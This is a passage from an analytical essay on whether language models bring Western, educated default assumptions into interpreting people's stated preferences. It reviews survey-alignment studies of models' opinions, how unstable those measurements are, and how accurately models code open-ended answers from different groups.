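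To predict what the woman will want when her brother comes home, the learner needs information about whether she was staying willingly. This is true even if we define a preference, as an economist might, to include everything that moved her, including duty. Her choice to stay would then reveal her preference by definition, but only her preference while her brother was abroad.

### Whom the samples represent

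These studies are part of a wider criticism of psychology. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that researchers had drawn conclusions about people in general from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) samples, and that WEIRD people are often unusual compared with the rest of the world. Lillard, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, similarly writes that accounts of how people understand one another's minds and behaviour rest mainly on European-American experience. Language models are trained on these accounts too, and could learn from them to assume that all people choose according to their personal preferences.

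Some evidence suggests that the criticism matters less than it might seem. *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and Klein and colleagues found little difference in effect sizes between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. But a typical psychological effect is a difference between two conditions, so two populations can show the same effect while starting from different levels. If Americans described both kinds of action as choices 80% of the time and Indians did so 60% of the time, the effect would be zero in each country, but a model that learned about choice from Americans would still be wrong about Indians.

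Many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the studies. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims (55%) from papers published between 2009 and 2018 held up. This is a good reason not to rely on any single result about choice. The gap between liking and choosing seems more reliable than most, since researchers have found it with pictures and real pens, and in Japan as well as India.

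The strongest objection is to using countries to represent cultures. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies of cultural values, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power, and found that between 79% and 84% of the variation lay within countries. Occupation, divided into only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in the acceptance of unequal power, much more than country did. For individualism, the best grouping had four clusters that largely followed personal and national wealth. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

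Their data points were sample averages, which hide differences between individuals, so the share of variation within countries is probably even higher for individuals. They note that country explained only 4.2% of the variation in people's answers in the original survey by Geert Hofstede, whose list of values they used. But single survey answers are noisy, so that figure probably understates the influence of country.

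Even so, two countries can differ substantially when 80% of the variation is within countries. Suppose two equally large populations have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. If country accounts for 20% of the variation, their averages are a full standard deviation apart. If one person is then picked at random from each, the person from the more individualist country will be the more individualist of the two about 76% of the time. If country accounts for 4.2%, this falls to about 62%, which makes country a poor basis for deciding what a particular woman means by "family".

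Taras and colleagues' results undermine the use of country as a stand-in for culture, and populations can differ in other ways. Savani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which middle-class European Americans liked a pen more if they had chosen it themselves, but working-class European Americans didn't. The Association for Psychological Science's *Freedom and Choice, Culture and Class* describes a talk in which Hazel Markus argued that most Americans don't equate freedom with having more choice. Groups within the United States also differ in which words they mark as reasons. A model that uses middle-class Americans as its standard could therefore misread many other Americans, and measuring its accuracy country by country wouldn't reveal this.

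### How large a difference would matter

Populations can differ greatly in how often they give a certain kind of reason without misleading a learner. Suppose people in one country say "I have to" twice as often as people in another, whatever their goal. The phrase is then twice as likely both from those who stay reluctantly and from those who stay willingly, so the likelihood ratio doesn't change. Miller's results and those of Morris and Peng concern how often people give each kind of explanation, so on their own they don't show that a model would go wrong.

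The pen experiment comes closer to measuring a likelihood ratio, because the ratings showed which pen each student liked best. If the students who passed over their favourite were spread evenly across the other four pens, a Californian was 21 times as likely to take her favourite as any particular other pen (84% against 4%). In Mumbai the ratio was about 6.5. A learner that applied the Californian ratio in Mumbai would assign an 84% probability to a student having taken her favourite, when the correct figure is 62%. Its inferences would be overconfident but still in the right direction, and further choices would improve them if the exceptions were random. But the exceptions may be systematic. If a student regularly takes the practical pen, shoes and umbrella over ones she likes better, every choice will strengthen the learner's mistaken belief that she likes practical things best.

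A reason can mislead the model more badly. Suppose that in the population the model learned from, people who stay reluctantly are four times as likely to say "I have to" as people who stay willingly, but that in the woman's community both groups are equally likely to say it (these numbers are invented). Her words should not change the model's estimate that she is reluctant. But if that estimate starts at 50%, it will rise to 80% after one such remark and to over 98% after three.

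As in the job example, the direction of the evidence matters more than its strength. A fall in the ratio from 1.5 to 0.8 reverses the direction, so it could do more harm than the pen experiment's fall from 21 to 6.5, which only weakens the evidence.

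## Whose opinions language models give by default, and how stable the measurements are

When nobody tells a language model who is asking, its answers to opinion surveys tend to be closest to those of better-off, better-educated people in Western countries. Studies published since 2023 have found this pattern in models from American, European and Chinese developers. The overall direction is more stable than the individual answers, which a trivial change to the questionnaire can reverse. These surveys measure the opinions a model gives, which may differ from what it assumes when interpreting someone's preferences, such as those of a woman who turns down a job because family comes first.

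### Scoring a model against an opinion poll

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, developed a way to compare a model's opinions with those of particular groups. Their question set, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, on topics from guns to personal relationships. Pew records respondents' age, income, religion and other characteristics, so the researchers could calculate how each of 60 groups in the United States had answered.

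A group's answer to a poll question is a spread, with a certain percentage choosing each option. To get a comparable spread from a model, the researchers showed it the question and read off the probability it gave to each option's letter as the next word. They set refusals aside and scaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. Then they scored the match:

score = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

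N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Identical distributions score 1, and two distributions with all their answers at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

Suppose 40% of a group answers a question with "a great deal", 30% with "a fair amount", 20% with "not too much" and 10% with "not at all". Three imaginary models would score as follows.

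| Model's answers | W | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 25% on each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |

A model that always answers "a fair amount" matches the group's average exactly, but it scores worse than one that spreads probability evenly across the answers, which a model could do without understanding the question. A high score can therefore come from an even spread as well as from similar opinions.

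This may have affected the results for the nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs that Santurkar and colleagues tested. In their breakdown by income and political ideology, ada, a small OpenAI model without fine-tuning, was the best match for every group, with scores of 0.79 to 0.83. The much more capable text-davinci-003 scored only 0.66 to 0.72. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than in any real group of Democrats.

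Comparing groups within one model avoids some of this problem. Davinci, which was only pretrained, matched people earning under $30,000 better than people earning over $100,000 (0.80 against 0.78). Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on raters' choices, matched the higher earners better (0.71 against 0.69). OpenAI's fine-tuned models were generally closer to liberal, well-educated and well-paid Americans. This fits OpenAI's report that its raters were mostly young and had college degrees, although Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside the company knows who rated answers for its commercial models. The gaps are also small, since a difference of 0.02 is about a twentieth of a step on a four-option question.

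All nine models were further from the American public than any of the 60 groups was. They all matched poorly with people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. The group a model matched best overall was also its best match on only 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. For example, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion, although its answers on other topics were liberal. A model's political answers are therefore a poor guide to how it will answer questions about what a daughter owes her parents.

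### Comparing models with countries

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one model, made by their own company, Anthropic. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English and most of its raters were North American, but the amount of training on raters' choices made little difference to which countries it resembled.

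The Anthropic model's answers were also far less varied than people's. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model was closest to the Americans, but still differed from them by about 40 percentage points.

Atari and colleagues found a similar combination when they gave GPT psychological tests. Its responses were most like those of people in WEIRD societies, and the resemblance fell with a population's cultural distance from those societies (r = −0.70). Yet GPT was an outlier compared with people from around the world. A model can be closer to Americans than to any other group without closely resembling Americans.

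### The same lean in newer models

The most detailed recent evidence is European. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered each of 47 survey questions 20 times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer to each question. They then scored how closely the model's answers matched each respondent's, with 1 meaning identical answers.

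On average, the models were closest to people in Scandinavia and central Europe and furthest from people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians, equivalent to about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Within countries, the models were closer to people with more education and money. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, while women scored only 0.01 higher than men. Wightman and colleagues suspect that the religious gap partly reflects questions about gay rights and gender equality, which most models either refuse to answer or answer in support of equal rights.

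A person's country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how closely people matched a model. For every model, this was at least about as much as 15 social characteristics explained together, including age, income and religion. Reweighting each country's respondents to have the same social make-up barely shrank the national differences. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8% of the variation. Most of it therefore remained unexplained, and a model that resembles Swedes on average will still disagree with many Swedes.

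Country mattered less for most models on a subset of 21 questions, which describe a person who values something, such as tradition or success, and ask how similar the respondent is to that person. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, and country still explained much more than social characteristics did. Such values are closer than opinions on climate policy to the reasons people give for a choice. If the skew is weaker on these questions, surveys of political and social opinions may exaggerate how much a model's default differs between countries in ways that matter for interpreting preferences.

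The scores also have a flaw like the one in OpinionQA. On a scale from 0 to 10, an answer of 5 is at most five points from anyone's answer, so a model that stays near the middle never scores very badly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest overall scores, at 0.75 and 0.71, and both tend to choose the midpoint. If a model always did so, a person's score would depend only on how extreme their answers were, not on which side they took. Country explained only 7.3% for Mistral Large, but this low figure may reflect its tendency to choose the midpoint rather than a weaker skew. Wightman and colleagues checked for this problem and concluded that it doesn't explain their main findings. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also reports that models' answers for different countries were much alike and lay near the middle of almost every scale.

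Chinese models skew the same way as American ones. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten models from each country. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as loyalty and purity, and the other has 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. The researchers adjusted for the tendency of some people and models to rate everything highly, then measured how well each model's pattern of ratings matched each person's.

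Both American and Chinese models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey questions, Americans' similarity to the models was 0.30 higher than Chinese people's, on a scale from −1 to 1. That gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced this skew toward Americans only slightly. The main analysis of the World Values Survey questions excluded five models because they refused to answer some of them, for example on abortion.

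The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence because even the Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This could happen if the Chinese participants differed more from one another, since any fixed set of answers would then match them less well. Haslett and colleagues found that every model leaned further towards Americans than the Chinese average did, so that variation wouldn't explain the whole gap. The World Values Survey questions don't have this problem, because Chinese averages matched Chinese individuals best on them.

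Chinese models share this lean, so American raters are unlikely to be its only cause. Developers in both countries may train their models on much the same web text, or some Chinese models may have been trained on American models' answers. Either way, switching to a model from the speaker's own country may not remove the skew.

### How much the format changes the answer

Most of these studies put each question to the models in only one or a few forms. Khan and colleagues found that trivial changes of format could outweigh differences between countries. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, and either reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries'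 answers.

This shows how far the answers moved, but not whether the model ended up closer to a different country. A model's answers could move away from Americans' answers and still be closer to them than to Pakistanis'. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with reordered options and other prompt templates, and their findings held. But when the shifts are larger than the usual difference between countries, a ranking from one format is not very reliable, especially for countries with similar scores.

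Khan and colleagues also tested models on a task that didn't ask about their values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into 600 contrasting pairs, covering six cultural contrasts such as individualist versus collectivist. The models either chose the letter they preferred from each pair or rated each letter separately. The preference between individualist and collectivist letters changed significantly with the length of the rating scale and with the role the model played (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach), but not when the model had to give reasons. For letters with a long-term or short-term outlook, however, asking for reasons had the largest effect in the experiment.

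Some of these changes are reasonable. A career coach and a hiring manager may want different things from a letter, so a model that adapts to the role isn't necessarily unstable. The effect of the rating scale was small but is harder to justify. The effect of reasoning may matter most for a system that interprets preferences, because many current models reason before they answer and others don't. The same explanation could therefore be interpreted differently depending on a setting the speaker never sees.

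The researchers next examined whether a model's closeness to a culture on some issues predicts its closeness on others. Each model answered a values survey on behalf of 13 countries, 65 in all. The survey has six dimensions, such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty. The researchers grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, then again using fewer. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the six-dimension groupings little better than chance, but the same was true when the researchers used people's own answers. The difficulty of inferring overall similarity from a few dimensions therefore applies to cultures in general, and would remain even if models were perfectly consistent.

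Khan and colleagues also asked models to answer as people from particular countries would. With a standard prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average about six times the gap between people in different countries. With a prompt that software had optimized for the task, it was still nearly twice the gap between countries. Someone trying to guess how Nigerians would answer would typically do better to ask people in another country than to ask one of these models to answer as a Nigerian.

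In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In that work the model had to choose between lives in two countries. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries and got a similar kind of hierarchy when GPT-4o had to favour one side. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. They conclude that the hierarchy came from how the question was asked.

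That is a good reason not to describe the hierarchy as GPT-4o's considered view, but some uses of a model also force a choice. An assistant deciding whether to show the woman a job in another city can't choose the midpoint. A slight lean towards one reading of "family comes first" could decide what she sees, even if a survey with a neutral option would never detect it.

Röttger and colleagues compared forced choices with free answers on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements with no neutral option. Many models gave valid answers only when told to pick a side. Without that instruction, four out of ten never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the invalid answers, 95% included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion.

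GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B then had to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so these models probably tended to agree with multiple-choice statements or to disagree in free text.

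Independent random shifts largely cancel out over a long survey or many remarks, so the average can show a stable lean even though no single answer is reliable. But a habit of agreeing cancels out only if the survey balances statements that point in opposite directions. Without that balance, adding questions makes the result look more precise without correcting it.

Newer models differ greatly in how stable their answers are. When Wightman and colleagues put identical questions to each model 20 times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions it answered. DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%, and about a quarter of its answers differed from its most frequent answer to the same question. *DiSCo*, which gave six models multiple-choice questions about everyday life, measured the effect of order. Before some questions, the models saw a list of facts, one about each of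 the four options. They picked the option whose fact came first between 28% and 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the order of the facts changed, Claude Haiku 4.5 stuck to the same culture's option in 69% of cases and GPT-5.4 Nano in only 36%. Even 36% is far above chance, so the content influenced every model, but order also had a considerable effect.

### Defaults outside the questionnaire

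Defenders of the survey results can reply that the skew also appears when models write freely. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write each person's reply. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and named no country. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with real surveys.

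In English, all six models were closer to Americans than to people in the language's home countries. This was also true of five models in Dutch and three in Danish, but of none in Portuguese. So multiple-choice questions alone don't explain the American lean, but the lean isn't universal. The Portuguese result counts against the carry-over view, unless Portuguese training text conveys the views of Brazilians or Portuguese people unusually well.

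Getting better at a language didn't reliably make a model's simulated replies more like those of the language's speakers. It did for Google's Gemma models in all four languages, but for OpenAI's models it did so only in English, and in Dutch the match got worse. A model that writes fluent Dutch may therefore still attribute American views to its Dutch users.

The best predictor of cultural fit was consistency, meaning how closely a model's answers on a topic matched each other across repeated trials. Part of this relationship is statistical, because noise limits how strongly a measurement can correlate with anything else. The highest likely correlation between a noisy measurement and a perfectly accurate one is about the square root of the noisy measurement's correlation with itself. If a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.25, its fit will rarely exceed 0.5, even if its underlying assumptions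 are exactly right. The highest fit that Rystrøm and colleagues observed was about 0.4. A model with inconsistent answers and low fit could have very inaccurate assumptions about people, or fairly accurate ones that it expresses inconsistently.

One question in *DiSCo* is what people usually have for breakfast. The options are eggs, porridge, soy milk and toast, which come from surveys of the United States, West Java, China and the United Kingdom respectively. Across 304 such questions and 12 places, the models picked British or American options about 35% of the time, after an adjustment for how often each appeared. An even split would give those two places 17%. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria got 3% each, compared with an even share of 8%.

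Some of this lean may be sensible. The questions were in English, and someone who asks about breakfast in English is more likely to live in Britain or America than in Ethiopia. The labels are also loose, since plenty of people in Britain eat porridge. The added facts gave the models little reason to change their answers, although the paper presents the lack of change as evidence of a deeply entrenched default. The fact that porridge is common in West Java doesn't help a model that has no information about where the user lives. The experiment does show which answer a user is likely to get if she says nothing about herself, and users in Ethiopia will often get one better suited to people in other countries.

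Christian and colleagues studied reward models, which are used in training and don't answer surveys, and found that they favoured different values depending on which model they started from. Santurkar and colleagues read a model's probabilities directly, so their results don't depend on how it words its replies. Together with the imagined surveys, these findings make it unlikely that the skew is only an artefact of questionnaires. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also found that a multilingual model's moral judgments varied with the language of the prompt but still fitted WEIRD countries best. The instability findings therefore undermine precise scores and rankings more than they undermine the general direction of the skew.

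### Opinions, knowledge and assumptions

Even a perfectly stable survey might measure the wrong thing, because the opinions a model gives, the facts it knows about a group, and the assumptions it uses to interpret what somebody says can differ. In the example of the woman with the job offer, asking a model whether adult children should look after their parents gets an opinion, while asking how most people in her country would answer tests its knowledge. Neither answer directly shows whether the model will take her to mean her parents when she says "family comes first", which is what matters for interpreting her.

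A model's default opinions can differ widely from its beliefs about what a group thinks. In one example, Durmus and colleagues asked Anthropic's model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, this rose to 73.9%. About 31% of Russians actually chose that answer, the same as among Americans. The model's default answer was too permissive to represent Russians, but its prediction of their answer was too strict, and correcting one error wouldn't necessarily correct the other.

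If this model had to interpret a Russian woman's remark about her daughter's boyfriend, it might use its own permissive default and underestimate how likely she is to disapprove, or use its stereotype of strict Russians and overestimate it. We can't tell from either number which it would use, or whether it would take into account what she said.

The studies in this area ask models to do quite different things:

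| Task | What it measures | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer survey questions directly | Opinions the model voices | Santurkar and colleagues; Durmus and colleagues; Wightman and colleagues; Haslett and colleagues; Röttger and colleagues |
| Answer as people from a named country | Knowledge of a group | Durmus and colleagues; Khan and colleagues |
| Predict or choose for people it knows nothing about | Assumptions about people in general | Atari and colleagues; Rystrøm and colleagues; *DiSCo* |
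| Work out what a particular speaker wants from her explanation | Assumptions used in reading | None of these |

A model's assumptions about people in general come closest to the starting estimates in the job example. If a model describes ten random people and nine of them put their partner and children first, it has in effect given that goal a 90% probability. A model's own opinions are less similar to those estimates, because someone who thinks that children owe their parents nothing can still expect most people to disagree.

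Training could also change a model's measured opinions without changing how it interprets people. A developer that wants a model to stay out of controversies can teach it to choose the midpoint or decline to answer, which will shrink its measured skew. That training need not change what the model takes "family" to mean, so Claude Opus 4.7's preference for the midpoint is no evidence that it interprets people more evenly than other models do. Knowledge of a culture doesn't guarantee a good interpretation either. A model may be able to describe exactly what Korean daughters are expected to do for their parents, but fail to use that knowledge because nobody has mentioned Korea.

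The tasks in the first three rows don't include a speaker's own words, so they can't test whether a model takes a remark as evidence for the wrong goal.

### Testing whether survey fit predicts misreading

None of these studies tests whether a model more often misinterprets the groups that its survey answers match least. Santurkar and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a match on multiple-choice questions carries over to other uses of a model.

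Such a test would need explanations from people in several groups, along with what each person meant, which the speakers themselves would have to confirm. Several models would interpret the explanations and answer a survey in a range of formats. It wouldn't be enough to find that models misread Bulgarians more often than Swedes, because the Bulgarians in the sample might simply have said less. A fair analysis would separate three influences:

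error rate of model m with group g = a(m) + b(g) + c × distance(m, g)

Here a(m) is how error-prone the model is across all groups, b(g) is how hard the group's explanations are for every model, and the distance is how far the model's survey answers are from the group's. If the carry-over view is right, c should be clearly above zero. If c is about zero, survey scores don't help predict misreading.

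The shared skew makes it hard to measure whether resembling a group helps a model interpret that group's preferences. If every model is closer to Americans than to Chinese people by about the same amount, researchers can't tell whether models misread Chinese speakers because of that distance or because those speakers' explanations are harder to interpret. They need models that differ in whom they resemble. Among OpenAI's older models, davinci was closer to poorer Americans and text-davinci-003 to richer ones. If resemblance does help, fine-tuning like text-davinci-003's should improve a model's reading of rich speakers more than its reading of poor ones. Researchers could also create larger differences by fine-tuning copies of one model on the choices of raters from different groups.

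A negative result would also need careful interpretation, because noise in the survey scores pulls c towards zero, so a study that used only one questionnaire format could miss a real link. The survey should also include questions about what the model expects other people to want, since those expectations might predict misreading even if the model's own opinions don't.

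## Tests of how accurately models read what different groups say

In most of the studies that have checked, language models interpret what some groups say less accurately than what others say. None of these studies shows that the models' cultural assumptions cause the gaps, because the groups also differed in language, in how much they said or in how unusual their statements were. The clearest gaps were in models released in 2023. Researchers have tested newer models mainly on Americans, whose statements the best of these models can interpret more accurately than human readers.

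Most of the tests use a task from social science called coding, in which researchers sort the answers to an open question into categories. Trained people code the answers first, and a model's score depends on how closely it agrees with them. None of the studies asked the speakers what they had meant, so a misreading in these tests is a disagreement with a trained coder.

### Refugee parents' hopes for their children

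Ashwin and colleagues studied 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. The average interview has about 13 questions, and the average answer is 14 words long. Sociologists labeled the answers in 789 of the interviews with codes for their themes, and the study uses 19 of these codes. The sociologists distinguished concrete ambitions (becoming a doctor) from aspirations, which concern values (living with dignity), and split aspirations into religious and secular ones.

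ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 then coded the same answers. For each code, the models received a definition and four worked examples. They coded each exchange without access to the rest of the interview. The study compared them with iQual, a method that some of the same researchers had developed earlier. It trains a small statistical model for each code on the sociologists' decisions.

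Most codes apply to few answers, which makes ordinary accuracy misleading. If a theme appears in 3% of answers, a model that never finds it is right 97% of the time. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's labels that the experts agree with, and recall is the share of the experts' labels that the model also applies. Suppose the experts label 100 answers as containing a theme, and a model labels 200, including 80 of the experts' 100. The model's precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.53. A model that never applies the label has an F1 of 0.

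| Method | Average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.542 | 96.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.414 | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 | 0.290 | 85.4% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.274 | 85.1% |

All the language models did better than guessing, but iQual beat every one of them on 18 of the 19 codes. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because iQual could learn from nearly 600 coded interviews, while the language models had four examples per code. iQual's small models could pick up both how these parents talk and how these sociologists apply their categories, so we can't tell from their advantage which of the two the language models were missing.

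The language models also found most themes too often. In the experts' codes, secular aspirations were 1.2 times as common as religious ones, but in ChatGPT's they were about three times as common. ChatGPT must have been especially prone to finding secular aspirations, because an equal number of false finds in both categories would have pushed the ratio towards 1.

That is the error the carry-over view predicts if a model's default parent is a secular Westerner. But the definitions alone may explain it. The instructions for religious aspirations list specific things to look for, such as attending a madrassa or becoming a hafiz (someone who has memorized the Quran), and exclude anything the child already does. Secular aspirations are defined more vaguely. In everyday English, wanting your son to become a doctor is an aspiration, but this coding scheme classifies it as an ambition. A model that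 understood every parent correctly but used the everyday meaning would still find far too many secular aspirations.

### Errors that differ because the answers differ

For each code, Ashwin and colleagues tested whether a method's errors were related to the parent's refugee status, sex, age, education, income or experience of trauma, among other characteristics. For iQual, they found a relationship in one code out of 19, which is about what chance would produce. For the language models, they found strong evidence of a relationship in many codes.

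A relationship like this can arise even if a model reads everybody equally well. Suppose a theme is present in a share p of a group's answers. The model finds it in a share h of those answers, and wrongly finds it in a share f of the others. Then

share of answers in which the model finds the theme = h × p + f × (1 − p)

In an invented example, a model detects a theme in 80% of the answers that contain it (h) and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't (f), whoever is speaking. The theme is present in 20% of refugees' answers and 5% of hosts' answers, but the model finds it in 24% and 13.5%. It overstates the refugees' figure by 4 points and the hosts' by 8.5, so its errors depend on refugee status even though it treats the same kind of answer the same way for both groups.

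The formula also shows what equal error rates cannot do. Subtracting one group's figure from the other's gives

difference the model finds = (h − f) × true difference

The true difference of 15 points shrinks to 10.5, and anyone who knows h and f can correct for that. The difference keeps its direction as long as the model finds the theme more often when it is there than when it isn't. Unless a reversal is due to chance, it therefore suggests that the model reads the groups differently.

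Ashwin and colleagues do report reversals, where relying on ChatGPT's codes would have led to the wrong conclusion about which parents had low educational ambitions for their children. In the experts' codes, refugees expressed low ambitions more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's codes, hosts did so more often, although the difference was too small to be statistically significant. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy. The experts' codes showed no clear difference between boys and girls, and iQual's codes, which covered more interviews, weakly suggested the opposite. The researchers picked these examples from many comparisons, so some may be flukes.

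Even if ChatGPT did read refugees' interviews less accurately, the cause could be translation rather than Western assumptions. The models worked from machine translations into English. The interviewers had spoken either Bengali or Rohingya, and the Rohingya interviews were translated into Bengali first. Most refugees' words therefore probably went through two translations and most hosts' words through one, which could explain a gap between the groups. iQual did well with the translations, so they must have kept some of the meaning, but iQual could also learn their quirks from the coded interviews. The researchers didn't test whether ChatGPT would have made fewer errors with the original Bengali, or whether its errors came from assuming that the parents were Western.

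The models are also several generations old. Ashwin and colleagues kept their 2023 conclusion in the 2025 journal version of the study, which also covers Llama 3.

### Newer models on shorter answers

Soria (2026), in *High Agreement, Different Stories*, compared eight models with human coders on 3,200 answers from the UC Berkeley Social Networks Study. The models agreed with the human consensus on 82% to 97% of decisions about single categories. But even the best model reproduced the full set of human codes for fewer than 60% of the answers, because each answer involved about six decisions. A model that gets each decision right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all six right only 53% of the time.

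The main problem was again that the models found too much. They assigned 67% more categories per answer than human coders did, or about five for every three. They did this especially often with categories that need more interpretation, which fits the suspicion that ChatGPT found too many secular aspirations because that category was vaguely defined. When an assistant finds reasons that a person didn't give, those reasons can only come from its background knowledge.

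Agreement was lower for some demographic groups. Part of the gap disappeared when Soria adjusted for how long, clear and typical the answers were. The rest could come from the models' assumptions or from something else that Soria didn't measure. The adjustment may also hide some of the effect of those assumptions. An answer can look atypical because the speaker takes for granted something that most other respondents don't, and a model that misreads her for that reason shows the fault that the carry-over view describes.

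More reassuringly, the best models got the direction of differences between groups right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Misreading every group equally often wouldn't reverse the other 20%, so those reversals come either from models reading some groups less accurately than others or from differences too small to measure reliably. The models did particularly well on concrete questions, such as why people had moved house. The woman with the job offer is explaining something similar, although "family comes first" is less concrete than most reasons for moving.

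Hudde and Taflinger got better results in their study of young Americans' views on dating across party lines. The 1,419 respondents wrote about 15 words each, on average. The score was Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two student assistants scored 0.65 and 0.66 against the researchers' own codes. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.72 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.71, while the weakest models, GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4, did much worse than the students. Most models improved when they were also given 200 answers the researchers had coded, especially on answers the students had found difficult.

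The difference between the two studies may be partly due to their tasks. Soria's coders could assign several categories to an answer. In Hudde and Taflinger's scheme, only 6% of answers had more than one category, so a model had little opportunity to add reasons that weren't there. Real explanations can include any number of reasons.

Hudde and Taflinger also checked the coding against data that don't depend on anyone's reading of the answers. The same respondents had rated fictional dating profiles, some of which showed the person's politics. People whom the researchers had coded as unwilling to date across party lines reacted badly to profiles from the other party, while those coded as willing hardly reacted. The results were almost identical with the models' codes, even those from mid-range models. So the models could tell who was willing well enough to predict behaviour. The test is weaker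 evidence of whether they understood people's reasons, because it used only the broad groups and ignored finer categories, such as whether someone was unwilling because of different values or for fear of arguments.

The study breaks errors down by category and by how ambiguous an answer was, but not by the respondents' sex, region or party, so a high average could hide a large gap between groups. If a model reads 75% of answers correctly in nine tenths of the sample and 50% in the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy is still 72.5%. Hudde and Taflinger have published their data, so others may be able to check for such gaps. Ambiguous answers are a likely source of them. At least one student disagreed with the researchers on 44% of the answers, and the models also did much worse on those. Any group that tends to give such answers will be misread more often by both people and models.

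Models can also agree poorly with human coders for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo sort answers from a German survey into 22 categories. The sample held about 5,000 answers, each giving a reason for taking part in the survey. Two human experts agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.91), but the only model that did well enough to be useful was one the researchers had fine-tuned on coded answers. The others made more errors in some categories than in others, which distorted the resulting breakdown of people's reasons for taking part.

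Germany is a rich Western country, so cultural distance is unlikely to explain most of this. The language and the coding scheme may both have contributed. The scheme separates interest from curiosity and has four categories for people who want to help: helping science, politicians, society, or no one specific. A model can understand what someone means by "I find it interesting" and still choose the wrong category. Coded examples show a model how the researchers separated the categories, which may also be much of what iQual learned in Bangladesh.

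### Summaries of life stories and opinions

In coding, researchers decide in advance which differences matter. A model that writes a summary has to select those differences itself, as an assistant does when it works out what someone wants from a long explanation.

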